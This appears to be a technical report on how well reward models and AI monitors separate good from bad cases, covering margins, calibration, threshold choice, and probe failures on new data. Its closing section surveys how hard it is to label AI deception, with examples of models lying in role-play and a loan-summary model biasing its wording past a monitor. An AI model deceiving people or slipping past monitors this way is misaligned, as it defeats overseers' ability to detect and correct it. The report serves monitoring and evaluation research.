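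A popular way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much their scores differ, but the scores can differ even when the models agree on the margin between two answers. For example, one model might score answers A and B at 3 and 1, while another scores them at 8 and 6. The models differ by 5 points on each answer, but both score A 2 points higher than B. An analyst who looked only at the variance of the scores would wrongly conclude that the models are very uncertain about this pair.

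*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) measured how much ten reward models trained under identical conditions disagreed about scores and about margins. Across four sets of prompts, the median variance of the score for the preferred answer ranged from 3.81 to 5.14. Some of that variance may come from a constant that each model adds to the scores of both answers. Such constants cancel in the margin, so the study also measured the variance of the margins. The models disagreed about margins too, though much less on reasoning questions. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, addresses the constants during training by adding a penalty that keeps each model's scores centred on zero.

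Each prompt's constant matters if an operator wants one cut-off for acceptable answers across all prompts. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took 948 real chatbot replies, each labelled by whether the user's next message showed satisfaction, and measured how well reward models' scores separated the satisfactory replies from the others across different conversations. Their own model, trained on labels for single replies, had a clearly higher AUROC than models trained on pairs. It had an advantage, because its training labels came from the same kind of conversation and nearly the same labelling procedure as the test labels. Still, the result is what we would expect if training on pairs leaves each prompt's constant undetermined.

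### Multiplying every margin

Multiplying all margins by the same positive number does not change their signs or their order by size, so accuracy and type-2 AUROC stay the same. The probabilities, and therefore ECE, can change a great deal.

Suppose a reward model judges 300 pairs of answers, 100 each with margins of 0.5, 1 and 2. It gets 62, 73 and 88 of them right, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The table shows the effect of dividing or multiplying all its margins by three (own calculations).

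| Margins multiplied by | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 59% | 74% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Type-2 AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

This is temperature scaling applied to margins, and a developer with labelled pairs can reverse it. But until someone does, a margin of 2 from one reward model can't be compared with a margin of 2 from another. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) noted that different reward models have different scales.

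### A fall in ECE that accuracy could explain

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* builds a reward model by prompting a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9, reading off the probability of each digit, and using the average rating as the reward. An optional second method also trains the model on labels that mark each answer as bad, normal or good. The paper reports the accuracy and ECE of three 32-billion-parameter models on RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. The last column shows the ECE that a model with the same accuracy would have if its confidence were always 96.3% (own calculation).

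| | Accuracy | Reported ECE | ECE at a constant 96.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 | 69.6% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Trained on pairs | 81.0% | 10.6% | 15.3% |
| Trained on pairs and quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% | 5.4% |

The paper credits training on quality labels with preventing overconfidence, and reports that ECE fell by 80.6% from the first model to the third. With constant confidence, ECE would still have fallen by 79.8%. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore have come from better accuracy, with no change in how confident the model was or in how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

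The middle model doesn't fit this account. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so that model's average confidence was at most 91.7% (own calculation). It may have been less confident than the other two, but the published figures give only upper limits on their average confidence.

These figures also describe tiers of ratings rather than reward margins. Before calculating ECE, the researchers grouped ratings into three tiers (1–3 bad, 4–6 normal, 7–9 good) and compared them with tier labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The accuracy in the table is probably the share of answers placed in the right tier, because it differs from the two trained models' accuracy on RewardBench pairs (91.3% and 88.9%). The point about constant confidence holds for tiers as well as pairs, but the table doesn't show whether a large margin means a reliable preference.

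Training on quality labels appears to have raised accuracy on tiers by ten points and lowered accuracy on pairs by two. This is plausible because the extra training was on tiers. Tiers also depend on the constant offset in the ratings, which cancels out when two answers are compared. Adding 2 to every rating would move many answers from normal to good without changing which answer is preferred in any pair.

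The paper also shows that the extra training pushes ratings of 100 clearly good answers towards 7–9 and those of 100 clearly bad ones towards 1–3, and concludes that the scores are more reliable. But the model without this training already rated most good answers above 5 and most bad ones below 5. Moving the two groups further apart improves discrimination only if they overlap less afterwards, and AUROC would show whether they do.

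### Accuracy at large margins

Peng and colleagues tested margins more directly. They kept only the pairs from RM-Bench, another test set for reward models, that had a margin above 0.2 on their model's four-point scale. About half the pairs remained, and the model was right on 87% of them.

The model has two versions, with overall accuracies of 77.0% and 78.4% on these pairs, and the paper doesn't specify which one it used here. At 77.0%, 100 pairs contain 77 right verdicts and 23 wrong ones, and the confident half contains 43.5 of the right ones and 6.5 of the wrong ones. The type-2 hit rate is then 56%, the type-2 false-alarm rate is 28%, and accuracy on the other half of the pairs is 67%. At 78.4%, these values are 55%, 30% and 70%. Joining that one point to the corners of the type-2 ROC curve gives an area of 0.63 or 0.64 (own calculations), and the full curve would probably give a somewhat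 larger area.

So the margin is informative, but only moderately. If margins were normally distributed with equal spread, a model with 77% accuracy would be right on 89% of the half of answer pairs with the largest margins, and a model with 78.4% accuracy would be right on 91% (own calculation).

Peng and colleagues also report an ECE of 2.8% for their model and 8.8% for an older one, ArmoRM. They fitted Platt scaling on half the pairs to turn margins into probabilities, then calculated ECE on the other half. Even useless margins can have a low ECE after this rescaling, so the accuracy on the confident half is better evidence about their model's margins.

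Two other studies used confidence to decide which pairs to examine further. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge that reads two answers and writes A or B. Their margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two letters, and accuracy rose with it on all three training sets. If the margin was below 5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3% for the more likely letter, the judge wrote out some reasoning before giving a final verdict.

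On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 81.9% when the judge reasoned only about pairs with a margin below 5. It rose to 84.2% when the judge reasoned about every pair, so reasoning about the selected pairs achieved 76% of the possible gain. We would need the share of pairs with a margin below 5 to tell whether the margin selected them well, because reasoning about a random 76% of pairs would do equally well on average.

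Xu and colleagues trained a small model to compare pairs of answers and sent the pairs it was most uncertain about to DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger and slower judge. In a comparison condition, they instead sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Accuracy | None sent | 42–44% sent at random | 42–44% most uncertain sent | All sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
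| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, uncertainty captured 86% of the possible gain and random choice 36%. On RM-Bench the shares were 69% and 45% (own calculations).

Xu and colleagues measure uncertainty by estimating how unlike the training data a pair is, rather than by the margin. They reason that a small margin may only mean that the two answers are about equally good, in which case a stronger judge can't help much, whereas it may well help with unfamiliar material. The gain from sending a pair to the stronger judge therefore depends on that judge as well as on the small model's ability to recognize its errors. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose by 24 points in both mathematics and code, but by only 6 in chat and less than 2 in safety. A simple rule that sent only mathematics and code might have captured much of the benefit.

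### Scoring confident and unconfident verdicts

*RewardUQ* evaluates models that give each answer a score r and an uncertainty u. Each answer gets an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant that sets the width. A verdict counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap, which happens when

|r(A) − r(B)| > β × [u(A) + u(B)]

The size of the margin divided by the total uncertainty is therefore a confidence score, and β is its threshold. Varying β would trace a full type-2 ROC curve. *RewardUQ* instead fixes β for each method and counts four kinds of verdict. If T verdicts are right, CT of them confidently, and F are wrong, CF of them confidently, its ranking score is

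CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT)

With α = 0, this is the type-2 hit rate minus the type-2 false-alarm rate. The paper relates that version to Youden's index, a measure from medical testing. This version doesn't depend on accuracy, so a poor model could rank as high as a good one. The researchers saw this as a drawback and set α to 0.2 so that accuracy counts too.

This has an unfortunate effect, as two hypothetical models show. Both are right on 90 of 100 pairs (own calculations).

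| | Right and confident | Wrong and confident | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative confidence | 54 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Always confident | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.62 |

With the setting that *RewardUQ* uses, the model whose confidence contains no information ranks higher. The study also required a low ECE when choosing each method's settings, but that wouldn't exclude the second model. If it gave every preferred answer a 90% chance of being better, with narrow intervals, it would be perfectly calibrated.

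*RewardUQ*'s main finding is that the choice of starting model mattered more than the method of estimating uncertainty. Models already tuned as reward models did best, but they were also more accurate, so the ranking score alone doesn't show how much better their confidence estimates were.

A limited search found no study that reports the AUROC of reward margins, or of disagreement within an ensemble, for separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The closest older result is in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), where ensemble disagreement correlated moderately with error on synthetic data. Using the ensemble to choose which real comparisons people should label brought no significant improvement. Researchers who have plotted accuracy against margin already have the data they need to calculate the AUROC.

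### Which property each use needs

A developer who generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best one needs only the ranking within that prompt, so constants, scale and calibration don't matter. The scores do need to be fine-grained enough to separate similar answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that using the single most probable rating instead of the average lowered accuracy by 9 to 17 points, mainly because so many answers tied.

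Accuracy on pairs is an imperfect guide even to how well a reward model chooses among several answers, because the choice depends on the top of the ranking. On a test with 32 answers per prompt, the model with extra training on quality labels did better than the one without (67.3% against 66.1%), although it did worse on RewardBench pairs. The two tests also contain different questions, which may explain part of the reversal.

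Scale matters in reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour. (This β is unrelated to the one in *RewardUQ*.) The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any two answers,

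new odds of A against B = original odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The constant for each prompt cancels here too, but the scale doesn't. With β = 1, a margin of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a margin of 4 multiplies them by 55. If all the margins double, a developer can compensate by doubling β. But if the margins are too wide on mathematics and too narrow on chat, training will push harder on mathematics, and no single β can correct that. Some training methods divide the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which removes the scale but also turns trivial differences into large ones.

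Scale also matters when a developer combines two sources of reward. Xu and colleagues turned each verdict from the strong judge into a margin by assigning it a probability close to 1. A probability of 99% would give a margin of 4.6, and 99.9% would give 6.9 (own calculation). The choice of probability determines how much the judge's verdicts count relative to the small model's.

To choose a fixed share of doubtful pairs to send to people, confidence scores need good type-2 discrimination. If the rule is instead to send every pair below a fixed confidence level, the scores also need to be well calibrated.

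### A preference for long answers

A bonus for length raises the margin r(A) − r(B) when A is longer and lowers it when B is longer. Across many pairs, this acts as noise that lowers d′ (see the first section). Moving the threshold can't remove it, because the two kinds of pair need opposite corrections.

RM-Bench can be used to estimate the size of such a preference for length and formatting combined. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the same style as the worse answer in normal pairs, and the less elaborate style in hard pairs. Suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the better answer has an average advantage of q, and a more elaborate style adds b to an answer's score. The expected accuracies are then Φ(q + b), Φ(q) and Φ(q − b), so b is half the difference between z(easy accuracy) and z(hard accuracy). The accuracies below come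 from Peng and colleagues, and the last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | q, from normal pairs | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% | 0.79 | 0.23 |

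Skywork and ArmoRM are about equally good at recognizing quality when style is the same, but Skywork's style bonus is twice as large as ArmoRM's. The bonus outweighs the average difference in quality, so Skywork scores the worse answer higher in most hard pairs. On an even mix of easy and hard pairs, its accuracy would be 65.5%, compared with 71.9% on normal pairs. The bonus also raises Skywork's score on easy pairs above that of Peng and colleagues' model, so it would improve Skywork's result on a test set made up mostly of easy pairs.

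Skywork's margins would also mislead an operator on the hard pairs, where its type-2 AUROC is 0.43 under the same assumptions (own calculation). Its wrong verdicts therefore tend to have larger margins than its right ones. If the operator sent the pairs with the smallest margins to human reviewers, those pairs would contain a smaller share of errors than a random sample.

### A preference for the first answer

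Answer order can produce a real threshold shift. A judge that reads both answers together may favour whichever comes first, which adds the same amount to the first answer's margin in every pair, whether or not it is the better answer. A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't have this bias, because its score for an answer doesn't depend on the answer's position.

A judge might have a d′ of 2 for telling whether the first answer is better, and a c of −0.5 because it favors whichever answer comes first. It would choose the first answer in 93% of the pairs where that answer is better and in 31% of the pairs where it isn't. Its accuracy would be 81% if the order were random, 93% if the better answer always came first, and 69% if the better answer always came second (own calculations).

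Zhu and colleagues' judge is instructed to ignore both length and order. Xu and colleagues dealt with order more dependably by training their model on every pair in both orders and running it on both orders at test time. If the true margin is m and a preference for the first answer adds k, the model returns m + k in one order and −m + k in the other. Half the difference is m, so the preference cancels without having to be measured. In the example above, this would restore an accuracy of at least 84%, but the judge would have to run twice. Swapping does not correct a preference for long answers, because the longer answer is still longer in either position.

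## Choosing, moving and transferring the threshold

A monitor's discrimination limits which pairs of hit and false-alarm rates it can achieve, and the operator chooses among those pairs by setting a threshold. With a badly chosen threshold, even a monitor that discriminates well can do more harm than good.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a share p of transcripts is deceptive, each miss costs M and each false alarm costs F. As before, honest scores average 0, deceptive scores average d′, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor flags any score above t. The expected cost per transcript is

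p × M × Φ(t − d′) + (1 − p) × F × Φ(−t)

Raising t a little adds misses and removes false alarms. The cost is lowest where these two effects cancel, at the score where the curve for deceptive transcripts is (1 − p)F/(pM) times as high as the curve for honest ones. With equal spreads, the ratio of the two heights at any threshold is e^(d′c). Setting this equal to (1 − p)F/(pM) and taking logarithms gives the best threshold:

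c* = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)] / d′

The version that weights both kinds of error equally, which maximizes accuracy, comes from Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. They stress that a threshold can be optimal only for a stated goal. Correct verdicts may also have value. In an example from *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, a commuter benefits from driving on a wet day and from cycling on a dry one. F and M should then each be the difference in value between the wrong outcome and the right one for the same case.

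If a monitor has a d′ of 2, one transcript in every 1,000 is deceptive, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives c* = ln(999/100)/2, or about 1.15. The table compares this threshold with three alternatives for 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them deceptive (own calculations, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1).

| | Never flag | Neutral (c = 0) | Cheapest (c = 1.15) | Most accurate (c = 3.45) |
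|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0% | 84% | 44% | 0.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 16% | 1.6% | 0.0004% |
| Honest transcripts flagged | 0 | 15,850 | 1,570 | 0 or 1 |
| Share of flags that are right | – | 0.5% | 3% | 63% |
| Total cost | 10,000 | 17,400 | 7,200 | 9,900 |

At the neutral threshold, this monitor costs more than having no monitor at all. At the most accurate one it flags almost nothing.

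Only 3% of flags are right at the threshold that minimizes expected loss. That threshold is low because a miss (M) is treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm (F). A flag is worthwhile whenever the chance of deception exceeds F/(F + M), here 1/101, and every flagged transcript meets that standard. An operator who wanted half the flags to be right would have to raise the threshold until the monitor caught only about 1.5% of deceptive transcripts. Even a monitor that caught every deceptive transcript with 1% false alarms would be right on only 9% of its flags (own calculations). If reviewers become careless when nearly every flag is false, false alarms do more harm than the operator assumed, and the threshold should be higher.

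Small errors in the threshold add little to the total cost. Setting it at 1% false alarms instead of 1.6% adds less than 2%. But an operator who thought one transcript in 100 was deceptive, when the true rate was one in 1,000, would choose a threshold near zero and raise the total cost from about 7,200 to about 17,400.

Discrimination limits how much any threshold can reduce costs. With the same costs and base rate, the best threshold reduces the total cost, compared with never flagging, by 1% if d′ is 1, 28% if d′ is 2 and 65% if d′ is 3 (own calculations).

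The formula for c* assumes that the scores of good and bad cases have equal spreads. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of choices by animals, uses a more general rule, which multiplies each score distribution by its base rate and reward, then finds numerically where the two scaled curves cross. If bad cases vary more than good ones, the curves can cross twice, because very low scores also become more typical of bad cases. An operator with many labelled cases can skip the formula and calculate the loss at every threshold.

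### When the base rate changes

If a detector returns a calibrated probability, the operator can flag everything above F/(F + M) without knowing d′. But a probability calibrated at one base rate is wrong at another. Suppose developers calibrate a probe on a set that is half deceptive, and it gives a transcript a 90% chance of being deceptive, or odds of 9 to 1. Where one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, those odds become 9 to 999, or a chance of about 0.9%. That is just below the 1/101 threshold in the example above (own calculation).

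On the log-odds scale, this correction adds the same number to every score, so it moves the threshold without changing discrimination. An operator might try to get the same effect from a language model judge by stating the base rate in the prompt. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this on six open models, each before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and the prompt said that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

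Raising the base rate stated in the prompt from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal judge would add ln 16, or 2.77, to its log-odds for every text. The models before post-training added less, and most of the post-trained ones added more. An operator who can read the model's probabilities gets a more dependable result by leaving the base rate out of the prompt and adding the correction to the log-odds afterwards.

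### Naming a risk

Prompts can also describe the consequences of errors. Servajean and Servajean told GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 that one of two answers carried a high risk. The table shows c in each condition, and a higher c means a stronger bias against the second answer.

| | Task | First answer risky | No risk named | Second answer risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
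| | Speech or writing | −1.21 | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| | Missing "the" | −1.43 | −0.03 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| | Speech or writing | −0.43 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| | Missing "the" | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| | Speech or writing | −0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| | Missing "the" | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

In seven of the nine rows, c rises at both steps, as it should. The two steps in the wrong direction are small and not statistically significant.

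Discrimination mostly stayed the same. Of 27 comparisons of d′ between conditions, 19 showed no significant difference, four were inconclusive, and four showed clear changes. GPT-5's d′ differed by 18% between two conditions on the speech-or-writing task, and by 37% and 41% on the missing-word task. DeepSeek's differed by 13% on the speech-or-writing task. Each condition had at least 10,000 sentences, so changes this large would probably have shown up in other comparisons too if they had occurred.

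The size of the shift is harder to control than its direction. By the formula for c*, a shift of Δc is justified when relative costs change by a factor of exp(d′Δc). On the sentiment task, where all three models have a d′ of about 3.2, moving the risk from one answer to the other shifted the threshold as far as a 150-fold change in relative costs would justify for GPT-5, a sixfold change for Mistral and less than a twofold change for DeepSeek (own calculations, using d′ from the separate experiment on confidence). An operator who writes "high risk" in a prompt therefore has to measure the resulting rates for each model.

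### Changing the model itself

Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies, 0.65 and 0.64, but opposite biases in calling tools, so they need opposite corrections. Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT to measure such biases on a common scale, and then tried to change them.

Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. One set of four questions pairs each of two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with each of two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. The room's moisture is a whole number, with 0 as normal, and a rule scores the tool by how many steps closer to normal it would bring the room. The humidifier adds two steps, so it scores +2 in a room that is two steps too dry and −2 in one that is three steps too wet. "Yes" is correct when the score is above zero.

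A model's threshold is the score at which it would answer yes half the time, and the steepness of its change from no to yes measures its discrimination. Of the 21 models whose thresholds the test could determine, 18 had thresholds above zero, which means they were too reluctant to act. Size didn't determine the threshold, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

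Dong and colleagues first moved the threshold by *steering*, adding a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. They found the list by training a probe to predict the model's own yes and no answers. On When2Call, a separate test of when to call a tool, steering lowered the older Mistral release's c from 0.39 to −0.13 and raised its share of calls from 37% to 55%, while its accuracy fell by three points.

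This is weak evidence that the threshold moves independently of d′, because Dong and colleagues considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. Steering moved 11 of the 16 models significantly towards acting, but the effect passed both control tests in only four. One test compared the effect with that of random directions, and the other removed directions linked to traits such as refusal.

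Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, then removed the steering and tested the models on new questions.

| FLIPACT threshold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 |

No model's discrimination changed significantly on FLIPACT, although for two of the four the data couldn't rule out a meaningful change. On five outside benchmarks, the AUROC of the answer probabilities stayed within 0.02 of its old value for every model. But the criterion c moved towards acting in all 23 scored combinations of model and outside benchmark.

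Part of the shift in c was a preference for the word "yes". When Dong and colleagues reworded the FLIPACT questions so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift changed sign. That preference doesn't explain the whole shift, because c also moved on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. On those benchmarks, c moved further in the two models they checked than in copies trained simply to favour "yes".

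The shift raised balanced accuracy by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to use a tool, but accuracy mostly fell or stayed level where the model had been too ready to use one. Mistral had the largest drop, about ten points. It already caught nearly every case that called for a tool, so using tools more readily only added false alarms.

### Temperature is not a threshold

For a judge that answers with one word, raising the sampling temperature mainly adds noise rather than making the judge more or less strict. Let x be the log-odds that the judge assigns to "flag" over "pass". At temperature zero, the judge flags whenever x is above 0. At a higher temperature T, it flags with probability logistic(x/T). This is the same as adding random noise to x before comparing it with 0, with the noise growing in proportion to T.

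Suppose x has a standard deviation of 2 and averages −4 for honest transcripts and 0 for deceptive ones. At temperature 0, the judge has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, so d′ is 2 and c is 1. At temperature 1, the hit rate is still 50%, but the false-alarm rate rises to 6.8%, d′ falls to 1.5 and c falls to 0.75 (own calculations), even though the threshold on x hasn't moved. Lowering the threshold directly until the false-alarm rate reached the same 6.8% would give a hit rate of 69%.

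*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test that fits this account. A judge scored each of 30 responses for flattery, five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread among the five scores grew from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average of the five scores still ranked the responses about equally well, both because averaging removes much of the noise and because the test was easy, with only three widely separated levels of flattery. If an operator scores each transcript only once, the scores keep all of the noise.

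Temperature changes a model's answers to open-ended questions as well as its confidence, when that confidence is the probability of the words it generates. In Cacioli's corrected data, accuracy fell as temperature rose for all four models. Meta-I, which measures how informative confidence is, varied by less than 0.03 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of them. For the fourth, Llama-3-Base, meta-I varied by 0.10, and confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

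The finding that temperature shifts the threshold while raising the AUROC comes from an earlier analysis of three of these models. That analysis used the scoring program that often marked correct but wordy answers as wrong. The corrected study doesn't estimate a threshold, so the claim about the threshold still relies on those faulty labels.

### Thresholds on new data

A threshold set for 5% false alarms on a sample of harmless text keeps that rate only if later harmless cases get similar scores. The way the sample is counted also matters. A change in counting lowered the rebuilt Apollo probe's hit rate by 23 points.

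In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) show that a threshold can produce more false alarms when the harmless text changes. They tested five detectors of malicious prompts on four chat models, setting each threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured false alarms on harmless prompts from real users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, had a false alarm rate between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded 5%.

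Dolly prompts score lower than what real users write, so they put the threshold too low. This mattered more than the small sample size. With 200 prompts, chance alone would shift the false-alarm rate somewhat, but would rarely push it above about 9%. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of real prompts, false alarms stayed lower than with the Dolly threshold.

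Resetting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but hit rates fell. The table shows this for a linear probe. False alarms were measured on real prompts in both cases, and d′ was calculated for this report.

| | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold from curated prompts** | | | | |
| False alarms | 20% | 12% | 17% | 16% |
| Hits | 95% | 88% | 77% | 77% |
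| d′ | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| **Threshold from real prompts** | | | | |
| False alarms | 4% | 3% | 3% | about 5% |
| Hits | 71% | 68% | 51% | 40% |
| d′ | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The average d′ is about 2 at both thresholds, so the probe didn't get worse when its hit rate fell. Its earlier hit rate depended on about 2.5 to 4 times as many false alarms as the operator had agreed to.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change a detector's hit rate. For one category of malicious prompts, MTK's hit rate on Llama-2 went from 11% to 100% as false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator with a strict 5% limit on false alarms would call the detector useless for this category, while one who could accept 8% would call it excellent, even though both would see the same AUROC of 0.94.

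### Choosing a remedy

An operator should check how well a detector ranks messages before choosing a remedy for a low hit rate. In a pilot study by Laubrock, four commercial models judged short German chat messages, and none recognized more than 16% of the AI-written ones. Ranking the messages by confidence ratings gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt, and 0.20 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. A lower threshold would make Opus a fairly useful detector under the best prompts. No threshold can correct the ranking from GPT-5.4-mini, which tends to put the messages in the wrong order.

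When the ranking is good, moving the threshold is usually enough. Dong and colleagues found that steering five models towards acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing the direction and strength of steering with 50 labelled examples from each benchmark reduced that to one combination. Where the answer was a single word, adding a constant to that word's score, chosen with the same 50 examples, did as well as steering. Adding the constant is equivalent to moving the threshold and doesn't require access to the model's activations.

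Rescaling confidence has a similar effect. If an operator accepts every verdict above 90% confidence, Platt scaling changes how many verdicts pass, as moving the threshold would.

When the false-alarm rate has a fixed limit, a detector can reach that limit and still miss most bad cases, even with an AUROC above 0.9. Lowering the threshold would then exceed the limit, so the operator has to accept more false alarms or find a detector that separates cases better at low false-alarm rates.

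Improving the ranking requires new training data, different features or another model. When Dong and colleagues trained their four models on correct answers to FLIPACT questions, accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, and both discrimination (d′) and the threshold improved. But on other benchmarks, d′ rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled labels changed d′ about as much.

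New training data can even reverse a model's ranking. Laubrock added about 2,000 labelled news texts, some by people and some by AI, to the 20,000 conversations used to train a small model. The model then judged newspaper articles and textbook summaries better, but its ranking of chat messages was reversed.

Changing the source of the scores may work better than more training. In the same study, linear probes on the models' activations and simple word-count classifiers both separated human from AI texts well, while the models' own answers did not. An operator who needs to tell human from AI texts could use either method in place of the judge's answer.

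Probes also do worse on unfamiliar data, and resetting the threshold isn't enough to fix this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used only for testing. If the scores for malicious and benign prompts were normally distributed with equal spreads, the hit rate at 1% false alarms would fall from about 92% to 34% (own calculation).

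Some of that fall may still be a threshold problem. Fomin pooled scores from a different probe for each left-out dataset, and if one probe scores everything higher than another, the pooled AUROC drops even when each ranks its own cases well. But there is also evidence that the probes learned to recognize datasets rather than malicious prompts. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and since 11 of the datasets were each entirely malicious or entirely harmless, recognizing the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt correctly. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the activation patterns that identify a dataset all failed to close the gap.

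## Wrong labels, small samples and pooled data

Fomin's detectors of malicious prompts looked excellent partly because they could often classify a prompt by recognizing which dataset it came from. Faulty test data like this can distort any measure of discrimination. The labels may be wrong, there may be too few cases, or the analyst may have pooled groups that should be kept separate.

### Who knows which transcripts are deceptive?

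Testing a deception detector requires transcripts that are certainly deceptive and others that are certainly honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, the kind that matters most. In strategic deception, a system tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Whether a transcript qualifies depends on what the model believed and wanted, which researchers often can't determine from the text.

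Some behaviour misleads people without being intended to. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise do so without representing what Alice will believe. A harder case is a model trained to summarize loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides on them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It might have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think a simple habit of harsher wording is more likely in such a narrow task.

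Role-play can also make a label doubtful. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and racing adrenaline, as a novelist would. The answer counts as a lie under MASK's rules, but the model may have thought it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications.

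A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. By contrast, telling a model "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended a MASK role. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was sincere when it said so.

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and think none is enough alone. Researchers could look for any statement the model believes is false, regardless of intent, but they would still have to establish the belief. They could rely on the model's written reasoning, which is good evidence when it contains a plan to deceive. However, any deception the model doesn't write down would be labelled honest, so the test couldn't distinguish a detector of deception from one that only detects written plans. Training a known belief into a model helps only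 if someone can check that the model holds it. Agents doing ordinary work reveal more about their beliefs through their actions, but their behaviour also has more possible explanations. A detector trained on simple lies may well work on strategic ones, but confirming this requires examples of strategic lies.

One of their proposals uses no labels. Two equally capable players compete at a game that rewards lying, and only one of them gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful, provided it hasn't just learned which roles in the game call for lying.

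This argument is strongest against claims that a detector would catch a scheming model. It matters less to an operator who wants to know whether an agent deleted the emails it says it deleted, because the record of the agent's actions shows whether it did.

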